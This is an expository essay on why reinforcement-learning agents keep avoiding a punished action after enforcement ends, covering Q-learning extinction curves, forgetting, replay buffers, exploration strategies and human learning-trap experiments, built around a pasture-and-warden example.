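# Habit persistence and extinction of punishment-trained behavior in reinforcement learners

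## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The term refers both to a branch of machine learning, in which programs learn to collect as much reward as they can, and to a family of theories about how animals and people learn. An agent that learns this way usually gives up an act that brings a penalty. Its behavior after the penalties stop is harder to predict. Sometimes it resumes the act at once, and sometimes it keeps avoiding the act for a long time.

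Each morning, an agent can graze a closed pasture for a gain of 1 or stay out for 0. A warden fines every entry 5, so entering leaves the agent 4 worse off. After a few fined entries, the agent stays out. Then the warden leaves for good. Entering is now worth 1, so an agent that maximizes its reward should go in. One agent trained this way enters the next morning, while another stays out for thousands of days. Why do they behave differently?

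The agent violates the rule when it enters and complies when it stays out. The fine is a sanction, a penalty that follows a violation. Enforcement is the practice of imposing it.

### States, values and learning

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) sets out the standard formalism. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. The environment then moves the agent to a new state. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

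A state is whatever information the agent has about its surroundings. If the agent can see whether the warden is at the gate, then "gate with warden" and "gate without warden" are two states, and what the agent learns in one need not carry over to the other. Such an agent may walk in on the first morning after the warden leaves, because it has never been fined at an unwatched gate. Its compliance was conditional, holding only when its inputs indicated that a violation would be noticed. If the agent cannot see the gate, every morning is the same state, and it cannot tell from outside that the warden has gone.

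The agent's reward function, R, assigns a reward to each event: 1 for grazing, −5 for a fine, and 0 for an uneventful day outside. Jensen's notation includes the reward in the description of the environment, as a joint probability of the next state and the reward. For the pasture, it is better to keep R separate from the environment, because R does not change when the warden leaves. A fine would still carry a reward of −5, but entering the pasture no longer leads to one.

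Value is reward added up over the future. The value of an action in a state, Q(s,a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less by a discount factor γ. The agent does not start out knowing these values and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, the best-known method, it corrects its estimate after every action:

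Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the new estimate, which combines the reward just received with the reward now expected later, and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error by which the estimate changes.

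In the pasture, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, so we can treat each morning as a separate episode and drop the term for the future, which leaves Q ← Q + α(r − Q). Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent's initial estimate for grazing is 0. The first fined entry brings a reward of −4 and moves the estimate to −0.4. A second moves it to −0.76, and further fined entries would move it gradually toward −4. If α were 1, the estimate would jump to −4 after one fine, and a single unfined entry later would erase the fine's effect.

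An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would stop entering after the first fine. To keep learning about other actions, it has to explore, which means sometimes choosing actions that currently look worse. Jensen describes two common ways to do this. An ε-greedy agent picks at random from all actions with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the one that looks best. With two actions and ε at 0.1, it would enter the closed pasture on 5% of mornings, however large the fine had been. A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how sharply it favors the better option, so it enters less often as the estimate gets worse. With β at 1 and an estimate of −4 against 0, it would enter on about 1.8% of mornings. The proof that Q-learning converges on the best policy assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state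 indefinitely.

### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent, such as a Q-learner, chooses actions using stored values or preferences learned from past reward, without predicting what the actions will lead to. A stored value estimate is called a cached value. A model-based planner has a model, learned or given, of which outcomes follow which actions. At the moment of choice, it uses the model to predict the outcome of each option and picks the option with the best predicted outcome.

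A planner and a model-free learner respond differently to news that something has changed. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give the example of a blocked road. A planner that learns of the block can work out another route immediately. A model-free learner cannot use the news until it has run into the block and registered the prediction error, because a cached value is a sum with no record of its parts. In the pasture example, the model-free agent has stored a single value near −4 for grazing, rather than separate values of 1 for the grass and −5 for the fine, so it cannot remove the −5 when told that the fines have ended.

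Jensen simulated agents crossing a small grid toward a goal worth 50, losing 1 for each ordinary step and 100 for walking off a cliff. At the fortieth episode, Jensen moved the goal and attached a penalty of 5 to its old location. The planner adapted rapidly, but an agent that relied on learned state values had no comparable way to adjust. The comparison favors the planner somewhat, since Jensen also updated its reward function to match the change, and a planner in the pasture might not be told of a change. Planning also takes far more computation than looking up a cached value, because the number of possible futures grows very fast with the length of the plan.

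Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed behavior and habit. To tell them apart, they use a revaluation test, in which they change the value of an outcome and see whether behavior changes before the agent has experienced the new consequences of its action. In the usual version, as Drummond and Niv describe it, rats learn to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive by following it with an injection that causes illness. When the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers food, those with only moderate training press much less, while those with extensive training keep pressing. Daw and colleagues proposed that the first pattern reflects model-based planning and the second model-free learning. Their proposal is a theory of what habits are, and the test shows only whether a behavior responds to the change in value.

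### Suppression and active avoidance

Staying out of the pasture is suppression, also called passive avoidance. The agent withholds an otherwise rewarding act because punishment has followed it. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) describes the laboratory version, in which a rat presses a lever for food. Once it presses steadily, the experimenter makes the presses deliver a foot shock too, and the rat presses less or stops.

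In active avoidance, the animal must act to prevent the punishment. *Roadbumps at the Crossroads of Integrating Behavioral and In Vitro Approaches* describes a standard procedure that uses a two-chamber box. A light comes on, and after a set interval a tone and a shock follow. At first the animal runs to the other chamber when the shock arrives. With practice it moves as soon as it sees the light, and so avoids the shock.

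Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse punishment with avoidance, and suggest distinguishing them by whether a specific action causes the shock or prevents it. A punished rat is shocked for pressing the lever but can safely do anything else, whereas an avoiding rat must perform one particular action to prevent the shock.

The distinction between punishment and active avoidance matters here because their effects extinguish at different rates. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues list extinction as rapid for punishment and slow for active avoidance, and they note that punished acts often return quickly when the experimenter suspends the punishment. This is partly because punishment adds something unpleasant to an act without removing its reward, as *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* also points out. In the pasture example,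 the grass is still there, so the agent keeps its original reason to go in.

"Rapid" describes only a tendency, though. Severe punishment can end an act completely and permanently, according to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues. Even mild punishment can have lasting effects. In an experiment in *Handling and novel object recognition modulate fear response and endocannabinoid signaling*, rats received a mild foot shock and then returned to the same apparatus every two months, with no further shocks. After seven months, about 40% of them still would not cross into the black compartment. Seven months is a large part of a rat's life, but on that schedule it includes only three or four tests.

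A rat may stop pressing a lever because pressing brings shock, or because the lever and the chamber now frighten it. The first is punishment in the strict sense and suppresses the punished act, while the fear suppresses reward-seeking in general. Experimenters can separate the two by giving the rat another lever that delivers food and never shocks. If the rat still presses that lever freely, it has learned something about the punished act in particular. The equivalent in the pasture would be an agent that avoids the closed field but still grazes freely on the open one beside it.

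### Extinction and forgetting

Extinction is the decline of a learned behavior after the outcome that taught it stops. The word also names the procedure of withholding that outcome. In the pasture the procedure is the warden's departure, and the behavior that may decline is staying out, so extinction shows up as a rise in violations. (If the warden had stayed away from the start and the grass had died, the grazing itself would have undergone extinction, for want of anything to gain.)

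In a simple Q-learner, extinction erases the effect of punishment. Each entry without a fine brings a reward of 1, which produces a positive prediction error and raises the estimate for grazing until no trace of the fines remains. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of animal conditioning in which learning also follows prediction errors, treats extinction as erasure too. *The computational nature of memory modification* reports wide agreement that this assumption is wrong. Extinguished responses can return in animals, sometimes after only a delay, so some of the original learning must have survived.

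Forgetting needs no new experience of the act, only time. Standard reinforcement learning leaves it out: the value of an action the agent does not choose stays exactly where it was, for a day or for ten years. *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process* adds it as a separate rule for the unchosen actions:

Q ← Q + α_F (μ − Q)

The forgetting rate α_F sets how fast an unused value drifts toward the default μ. When an agent stays out of the pasture every day, its estimate for grazing still rises from −4 toward μ. If μ is above 0, the estimate will eventually pass the value of staying out and the agent will go in, even though it has learned nothing about the warden. If μ is exactly 0, the estimate approaches 0 but never passes it, so an agent that never explores stays out forever.

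This kind of decay may well be real. *Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation* cites work suggesting that models with decay can fit the choices of people, monkeys and rats better than models without it. So if an agent returns to the pasture after a long absence, an observer cannot assume that extinction caused the return.

### Three explanations of continued compliance

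If the agent still stays out long after the warden is gone, the explanation may lie in the agent's model, its stored values or its reward function.

The agent may still expect the sanction, in which case its model predicts a fine after entry and planning with that model values entering at 1 − 5 = −4. It may be acting on a cached value, choosing by its stored Q without predicting what the warden will do, and Q for grazing is still below Q for staying out. Or its reward function may have changed so that R now subtracts more than 1 for entering the pasture itself, which makes staying out better even when the model correctly predicts no fine and Q is up to date.

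The last change, internalization, alters what the agent finds rewarding, so that it values compliance independently of any sanction. Ordinary Q-learning cannot produce this, because experience changes the value estimates Q but not the reward function R. An agent that internalizes a rule therefore needs a further process that changes R.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A person might half expect a fine and also have come to dislike trespassing. All of these agents stay out on any single morning, but staying out is a mistake only for some of them. An agent that wrongly expects a fine, or acts on an outdated value, gives up a gain of 1 every day by its own reward function, while for an agent that has internalized the rule, the grazing is no longer worth having.

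## How stored action values outlast the punishment that produced them

An agent that stays out of the pasture because of an outdated value has one wrong number in memory, its estimate for entering. How long it keeps complying depends on how it corrects that number. In the one-step case the correction is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The reward r is the only part of the update that comes from the environment, and unlearning depends on subtracting the old estimate from it. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, proves that a rule with an error term extinguishes a response by the same fraction on each trial. A rule that only adds up past pairings, with no error term, never loses the response, however often the cue appears without its outcome. A pasture agent that added up its rewards would need four unfined entries, worth 1 each, to cancel each fined entry, worth −4.

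When an action leads to further choices, the full update also includes γ max Q(s′,a′), the discounted estimate for the next state. New information can therefore affect an estimate directly, through r, or indirectly, through the estimates for the next state.

The update changes only the value of the chosen action, so the warden's departure at first has no effect on the agent. On the first morning without a warden, the agent stays out, receives 0 as usual, and has no error to correct. Its estimate for entering remains −4 until it enters and receives 1. The counts below are of entries, not mornings, and an agent that rarely enters may take a very long time to reach them.

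### The extinction curve

Under certain fines, the estimate for entering settles where the prediction error is zero, at 1 − 5 = −4. The first unfined entry produces an error of 5. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to −3.5, and a second entry takes it to −3.05. Each entry closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so after n unfined entries

Q = 1 − 5(1 − α)^n

The estimate is −0.03 after 15 entries and 0.07 after 16. Entering then has a higher estimate than staying out, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate enters every morning. With α at 0.5, the estimate is −1.5 after one entry, −0.25 after two, and above 0 after three. A softmax agent changes more gradually, with each unfined entry making the next more likely. With β at 1 and α at 0.1, it enters on 1.8% of mornings at the start and on 24% after eight unfined entries.

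For a gain g and a fine f, the estimate starts at g − f and follows g − f(1 − α)^n. It passes 0 when

(1 − α)^n < g/f

The number of entries needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the fine. With α at 0.1, undoing a fine of 5 takes 16 entries, and undoing a fine of 50 takes 38. The larger fine leaves the estimate at −49, but the first unfined entry then produces an error of 50 and raises the estimate by 5. Each further tenfold increase in the fine adds about 22 entries.

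If the warden catches only a fraction p of entries, the estimate stays near the average reward, g − pf. Fines then deter entry only if pf exceeds g, and the condition for unlearning becomes (1 − α)^n < g/(pf). A fine of 5 on half of all entries gives an average reward of −1.5, and nine unfined entries are then enough for unlearning.

A fine of 50 on one entry in ten has the same average as a fine of 5 on every entry, but it makes the agent's estimate vary much more. If an agent that starts at −4 is fined, its estimate drops to −8.5 and then takes 22 unfined entries to rise above zero. From −4, it takes only 16. The agent has about a 19% chance of going that long without a fine while the warden is still at work, and it would then start violating the rule too early. Because an agent enters less often after a fine than after an unfined entry, its estimate tends to stay below the average.

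### Values chained over several steps

The choice that leads to a fine often comes several steps before it. Suppose the pasture lies at the end of a one-way lane, so that the agent decides whether to enter the lane and meets the warden later, at the gate. The agent updates its estimate for entering the lane only from its estimate for the gate, so the gate estimate has to recover first. Jensen shows the same process with a new reward, where the prediction error first appears at the reward and moves to earlier steps during training.

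With α at 0.1 and no discounting, the estimate at the lane entrance passes 0 at the 29th unfined entry, compared with the 16th for a one-step choice. Adding one more step to the lane delays this to the 42nd entry. Eligibility traces, which are fading records of recently visited states, shorten the delay by using a single error to correct the estimates for several earlier states.

If the agent can turn back at the gate, the maximum in the Q-learning update keeps the punishment from lowering the estimates for earlier steps. Standing at the gate is worth 0, because the best option there is to go home. SARSA, a variant of Q-learning, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. An ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 enters the pasture on 5% of its visits to the gate, so under SARSA standing there is worth −0.2. The agent learns to avoid the gate as well as the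 pasture, which keeps it further from the place where it could discover the change. In Jensen's cliff grid, the Q-learner walked along the edge, while the SARSA agent kept a safe distance.

### Learning rates that change

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes learning rates that shrink toward zero, and designers often lower α as the agent gains experience. If α is 1/k at the kth entry, the estimate is the plain average of all rewards from entering. This works well while the rewards stay fixed, but if the fines stop, each old one still counts as much as a new reward. After N fined entries, the agent needs more than N(f − g)/g unfined ones to raise the estimate above zero, so persistence grows with both the size of the fine and the number of times the agent has been fined.

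The table shows how many unfined entries it takes, after 100 fined entries, before the learner values entering more than staying out. It assumes a gain of 1.

| Fine | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 101 |
| 5 | 16 | 3 | 401 |
| 50 | 38 | 6 | 4,901 |
| 500 | 59 | 9 | 49,901 |

A learner can also adjust its learning rate, α, to its uncertainty. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, models animal learning with a Kalman filter, which stores a variance for each estimate and learns faster when the variance is large. Observations shrink the variance, but it grows again over time because the model assumes that the true values change gradually.

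With Gershman's simulation parameters, and assuming a single cue and a fixed rate of drift, the learning rate starts at about 0.5 and settles just under 0.1. If the agent then stays away for 100 time steps, the rate is back above 0.5 at its next entry, and one visit without a fine raises the estimate from −4 to about −1.4. In this model, the agent therefore needs fewer entries to unlearn the punishment after a long absence, whereas an absence makes no difference to a plain average. Gershman also lets the model estimate the rate of drift from the size of its errors, so learning speeds up further when an expected fine is missing.

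### Learners that store preferences

A policy-gradient learner stores a preference for each action, converts the preferences into probabilities with a softmax, and adjusts the preferences to increase expected reward. An actor-critic learner, a design also used in theories of animal avoidance, combines such preferences (the actor) with value estimates (the critic). These learners often persist longer than a Q-learner with a constant learning rate because preferences have no lower limit. Each additional fine lowers a preference further, while a Q-learner's estimate stops changing once it reaches −4.

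In *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) calculated how many updates a learner with two actions needs to undo earlier learning. They applied n updates with one action worth 1 and the other worth 0, then swapped the values and continued until the policy returned to its starting point. Policy gradient needs at least n updates after the swap. If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of updates so far, it needs at least 3n − 4√n + 1, or 261 updates to undo 100.

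The swap in the pasture is less symmetric because entering is 4 worse than staying out with the fine, but only 1 better without it. With small steps, relearning to enter therefore takes about four times as many updates as learning to stay out. For a fine of 50, it takes 49 times as many.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes also studied an update that pushes the policy toward whichever action currently has the highest value, regardless of the margin. With a step size of 1, it reverses the effect of 1,000 updates in fewer than ten. Such an actor would reverse its policy quickly in the pasture example, but only after the critic's estimate for entering had risen above 0. They also constructed a chain of decisions in which the number of policy-gradient updates needed at least doubles with each added step. They concede that this case exaggerates the problem because it requires enormous rewards, but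 policy gradient was also much slower in their experiments on an ordinary chain.

These learners slow down further when π, the probability of entering, is low, because the average policy-gradient update for entering is proportional to π(1 − π). At 1.8%, the update is about 14 times smaller than at 50%.

Avoidance persists partly because the agent seldom enters the state it learned to avoid, but more information does not remove the problem. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) tested agents that started with a strong preference for a worthless option among three. Neither agents using the standard update nor agents given the exact average gradient learned anything in 1,000 steps. An alternative update, which changes only the preference for the chosen action, let agents abandon the worthless option when rewards were noisy.

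That alternative also helped when Garg and colleagues swapped the left and right actions halfway through a driving task. They attribute the recovery to returns falling below what the critic predicted, which lowered the preference for the old actions and made the policy more random. No such drop occurs in the pasture when the warden leaves, because staying out still yields 0, as the critic predicts. Most experiments on changing environments make the old behavior fail, so they probably understate how long an agent would keep to a rule that still works as well as before.

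### Replay buffers

Many deep reinforcement learning systems learn from stored experience. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) describes the usual setup for deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate action values. A buffer holds the most recent transitions, often a million of them, and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. The learner trains on random samples from the buffer.

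After the warden leaves, the buffer still holds fined entries. Each time the learner samples one, its estimate of the value of entering moves back toward −4, even on mornings when the agent stays out. If training brings the estimate to the average of the stored entries, the estimate rises above 0 only when less than g/f of those entries, or one in five, were fined. If the agent enters at a steady rate and the buffer holds a million mornings, that takes 800,000 mornings. With a fine of 50, it would take 980,000.

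Prioritized replay, which samples transitions with large errors more often, can make this worse. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out that once the values have adapted to a change, the old transitions often have the larger errors. In the pasture, when the estimate reaches 0, a stored fined entry has an error of 4 and an unfined one an error of 1. If the learner samples in proportion to error without the usual correction, fined entries must fall below one in seventeen of those stored before the estimate can rise above 0.

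A smaller buffer clears sooner, but it can also slow learning. Liu (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, found that both too much and too little memory slow learning, even in a very simple setting. In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a deep Q-network recovered from a sudden reversal of rewards after a million steps when it had a smaller buffer and an exploration schedule adapted to the change. Designing that schedule required knowing when the change would come, and an agent in the pasture doesn't know that.

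Old data may not fully explain slow adaptation, however. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changed every two million steps. The performance of a learner with a million-transition buffer collapsed at the first change and stayed poor long after the old data had left the buffer. Smaller buffers helped only in some periods. PPO, a policy-gradient method that keeps only a short run of recent experience, avoided the collapse but did not recover steadily. A learner without a buffer recovered, although it also differed in how it normalized its inputs and limited its updates.

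A more selective remedy is to discard only the records that have become wrong. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a buffer that deletes the oldest transitions from states close to the newly visited one and keeps the rest. Agents that learned a model from this buffer could adapt to a local change in reward without forgetting distant states. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) proposes choosing how much history to use separately for each reward and each transition. In the pasture, either method could drop the fined entries and keep those about the open field, but only after new entries reveal the change.

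### Neural networks and similar states

A neural network uses the same weights to estimate values for many states, so an update in one state also changes the estimates for similar ones. Suppose the agent values entering each of two closed pastures, A and B, at −4, and both wardens leave. In a linear network with inputs of equal length, the change at B is the change at A multiplied by the similarity of the two inputs, ρ. If the agent enters only A, its estimate for A eventually rises by 5, to 1, and its estimate for B rises by 5ρ. The estimate for B therefore rises above 0 only if ρ is above 0.8. For a fine of 50, the threshold is 0.98.

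Spreading can therefore shorten persistence at a gate the agent never tries, but only if that gate closely resembles one it does try. Spreading can also prolong persistence, since a warden who still fines entries at one gate can keep the estimates low at others. Grazing on the permitted field does little to shorten persistence, however similar the field may be, because once the agent values that field correctly, grazing there produces no prediction error to spread.

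Networks can also become worse at learning, which is called loss of plasticity. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies this in PPO and relates it to how widely the policy varies its actions. Loss of plasticity would make punishment-trained behavior persist longer because each unfined entry would have less effect. Elsayed and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for the failures in their robot experiment, but their results do not establish that it was the cause.

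Deliberate forgetting has the opposite effect. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) pulls the estimates at randomly chosen states toward a baseline, whether or not the agent has visited those states. Adding this to two standard deep learners improved their average returns in all six changing environments tested. With a baseline of 1 and a forgetting rate of 0.01 per morning, the pasture estimate would pass 0 after 161 mornings without a violation.

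Störck and colleagues show that forgetting helps only when the old estimate is likely to be further from the true value than the baseline is. If the warden is still there, −4 is the correct value, and an agent that forgets it has to be fined again to relearn it.

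## How avoiding the forbidden act hides the end of enforcement

Once the warden has left, the agent needs repeated unfined entries to the pasture to correct its estimate, 16 of them if the fine was 5 and α is 0.1. An agent that expects to lose 4 by entering rarely enters, so the correction usually takes far longer than it would if the agent entered every morning.

### How long the entries take

An ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.05 enters on 2.5% of mornings, so 16 entries take about 640 days. The agent explores at the same rate however bad its estimate is, so its violation rate stays at 2.5% throughout that period and then jumps to 97.5%.

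A softmax agent with β = 2 and an estimate of −4 enters on one morning in about 2,980. The first unfined entry raises the estimate to −3.5 and cuts the next average wait to about 1,100 days. The wait after that is about 450 days. The 16 entries take about 4,960 days in total, but the last ten take only 84. Over the first 1,000 days, seven in ten such agents would commit no violations, and an observer could easily conclude that their compliance was permanent.

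The table gives average waits in days, starting from an estimate of −4.

| Exploration | First entry | All 16 entries |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 20 | 320 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.05 | 40 | 640 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 56 | 180 |
| Softmax, β = 2 | 2,980 | 4,960 |
| None (greedy) | never | never |

With faster learning (α = 0.5), three entries are enough, but the softmax agent with β = 2 still needs about 3,010 days because nearly all of that time passes before its first entry.

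A larger fine can lengthen the wait before an entry much more than it increases the number of entries needed for learning. Doubling the fine to 10 raises the number of entries needed from 16 to 22. For the ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.05, the total time grows in proportion, from 640 days to 880. For a softmax agent, the average wait for the first entry is 1 + exp(β(f − g)), which grows exponentially with the fine. With β at 1, doubling the fine raises this wait from 56 days to about 8,100.

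These figures apply only once the estimate has settled at −4, which takes a long time if the agent avoids the pasture. If β were 2 from the first day of enforcement, the agent would enter only about a dozen times in 1,000 days. Its estimate would then be near −2.9, and if enforcement ended at that point, its first unfined entry would come about 310 days later. The wait is longest when an agent explores freely while it learns the rule and explores less afterwards.

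Designers often use this kind of schedule. If ε is 10/t on day t, the agent never stops exploring entirely, as the convergence proof for Q-learning requires. But if the warden leaves on day 1,000, the expected number of unfined entries doesn't reach 16 until around day 24,500. If the warden leaves on day 10,000, the delay is ten times as long. If ε is instead 0.05 when the warden leaves and shrinks by 1% a day, the expected number of entries from then on is only 2.5, and the agent will almost certainly never unlearn the fine.

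### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described a general form of this problem. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Suppose that entering the pasture is worth 1, but one agent estimates its value at 3 and another at −1. The first agent keeps entering, receives 1 each time, and gradually lowers its estimate. The second stays out, so it gets no evidence about entering and its estimate doesn't change. Across many agents whose initial errors average zero, the estimates therefore end up too low on average.

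Denrell and March considered options that at first look worse than they are, perhaps through bad luck. The pasture agent's estimate of −4 was accurate until the warden left. After that, it was too low, and the same asymmetry kept it from being corrected.

Denrell (2020) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect also arises when learners sample a disappointing option less but do not avoid it completely. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise just one more. The expected average of all its payoffs is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. A bad start carries more weight because less evidence follows it. If the first two payoffs average −1, the expected final average is −0.67, whereas if they average 1,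 it is only 0.17. Denrell proves that the bias also arises with a constant learning rate, as in the Q-learner above.

A Bayesian learner, which starts from a prior belief and takes its sample size into account, avoids part of this bias. If its prior is right, its estimates are correct on average. But Denrell shows that with normal distributions, most Bayesian learners still end up with estimates below the prior mean if they sample more after a good start. The average comes out right because the low estimates rest on small samples and stay moderate, while the fewer high estimates can be more extreme.

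Fast learners fall into the trap more easily. *Predator or provider?*, which models how wild animals learn about people, found that animals which gave more weight to recent encounters were more likely to avoid humans whenever some humans were dangerous. Once they avoided humans completely, they could not learn to stay. Suppose the warden catches one entry in ten, so entering is still worth 0.5 on average. A greedy agent with α at 1 stops forever after its first fine. With α at 0.1 and an estimate of 0.5, one fine lowers the estimate to 0.05 and the agent keeps entering, although a second fine the next morning would stop it. A high learning rate therefore makes the agent more likely to stop entering in the first place, even though it reduces the number of unfined entries needed for recovery. Denrell and March likewise report that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect, but also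 makes learners stay longer with options that really are bad.

### Forced trials and exploration bonuses

Forcing the agent into the pasture gives it the evidence it misses by staying out. For the softmax agent with β at 2, two forced entries cut the expected time from 4,960 days to about 880. A greedy agent needs all 16 forced entries, because after 15 its estimate is still −0.03 and it never enters again on its own. In a similar procedure called response prevention, experimenters block an animal's avoidance response so that it stays where it can learn that no shock follows.

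An agent can also give itself a reason to try neglected actions. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyze a family of methods known as UCB, which add a bonus to each action's average reward. In the standard version, the bonus is

B √(ξ log t / N)

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, B is a bound on the rewards, and ξ is a constant. The agent takes the action with the highest total. The bonus for an untried action slowly grows, so the agent always tries it again eventually.

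With B at 5 and ξ at 1, a pasture agent under constant enforcement enters around day 655 and next around day 1,080, and each further wait is about two-thirds longer than the one before. If the warden leaves on day 1,000, the entry on day 1,080 goes unfined. The average reward from entering is still −3.5 after that entry, but the bonus is about 4.2, so the agent enters every morning from then on. Its behavior changes after one unfined entry, whereas the Q-learner needed 16.

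A policy that tries the worse action less and less often can take a very long time to notice that rewards have changed. Garivier and Moulines prove that a policy whose losses grow only as the logarithm of the number of rounds T when rewards are stable can lose at least on the order of T/log T when rewards change abruptly.

Two algorithms can help an agent discover that enforcement has ended. Discounted UCB gives old observations less weight, and sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent ones. If the window covers 100 days, an agent that has not entered for 100 days has no data on entering and must try again. How long it waits before trying again no longer depends on how long the warden was there, but while the warden is still at work, the agent is fined at least once in roughly every 100 days.

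### Learning from other people's violations

Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. If the agent watches a neighbor graze unfined and uses the neighbor's reward of 1 in its own update, 16 such observations correct its estimate even if the agent never enters. This works even for a greedy agent, provided the warden would treat both alike.

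Experiments with people suggest that the source of the evidence matters as well as the amount. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term learning trap for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. Participants saw cartoon bees that differed in four features, such as having spots or stripes and having antennae or none. Approaching a friendly bee earned a reward, while approaching a dangerous one brought a larger loss. Avoiding a bee brought no reward or loss, and participants didn't learn whether it was dangerous. Only bees with a particular combination of two features, say spots and antennae, were dangerous. Someone who avoids every spotted bee never suffers a loss, but misses a third of the friendly bees and never learns that spotted bees without antennae are safe.

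Rich and Gureckis (2015) describe an earlier version of the experiment in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, in which they told half of the 101 participants what each avoided bee would have brought. In a later test, this group chose correctly on 81.5% of trials, compared with 71.5% for those who learned only from the bees they approached. In simulations, a learner that received feedback on randomly selected trials avoided the trap, even though it got no more feedback than a learner that saw only the results of its own approaches. The trap also disappeared when they stopped the simulated learner from narrowing its attention to one feature. They note that the simple hot stove effect, with a single option and chance outcomes, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

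Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, tested whether watching someone else helps people correct a false belief. Participants gained 1 point from a friendly bee and lost 5 from a sting. They had 64 learning trials and then 32 test trials without feedback, and about half ended up following a one-feature rule. In another 64 learning trials, some participants saw a partner's choice after making their own, but not what the partner gained or lost. In the pasture, this would be like seeing a neighbor go through the gate without seeing whether the warden is inside.

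In the second of three experiments, the partner was a computer program. None of the 19 trapped participants who continued alone found the best rule, but a third of the 25 who watched a partner follow that rule did. In the third experiment, participants also read a description of their partner's rule, and the share that escaped rose to 80%, compared with none of the 19 who worked alone. Partners with a different one-feature rule also approached the wrongly avoided bees, but they helped much less. Even when participants could read that rule, only a little over 30% worked out the best one, and more than 15% copied the partner's mistake.

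Seeing someone else approach the bees they avoided was therefore not enough to get most people out of the trap. A follow-up paper, *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), reports five experiments in which most trapped learners stayed trapped after watching a partner follow the best rule, mainly because they had trouble inferring the rule from the partner's choices. In the pasture, a neighbor's entry is also hard to interpret, because the neighbor may have permission or may be willing to pay the fine.

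The bees never changed, so these experiments show how a false belief lasts but not what happens when a punishment ends. *Expecting the unexpected* (Li, Sumner and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the pasture case. Participants chose among four cartoon monsters worth 6, 2, 3 and 1 stars. After 40 of the 80 trials, the worst monster became the best without warning, at 8 stars. Children aged 6 to 12 explored much more than adults and were more likely to discover the change. However, before the change the worst monster only gave few stars and never took any away.

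Losses may make people slower to correct a mistaken belief. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) led participants to believe that one of two identical bags was better, then let them draw freely 84 times. When draws could win points, the false belief faded, leaving an average perceived difference of 4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. When draws could lose points but usually did not, participants still perceived a small difference, averaging 7 percentage points compared with about 9 at the start.

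Simply telling the agent that the warden has gone is enough for a planner, but a Q-learner cannot use the news.

### Careful agents can stay out too

A planner may also keep complying if nobody tells it that enforcement has ended. *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions* (Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues, 2015) calculates the best possible strategy for an individual in a changing world. At each step, the individual can rest, which earns 0, or try, which gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Trying succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% in bad ones. The probability that conditions switch at each step is either 0.4 or 0.01, and the individual has to infer both the conditions and the switching rate from the results of its own attempts. Trimmer and colleagues offer the model as a partial explanation of why low mood can outlast its cause.

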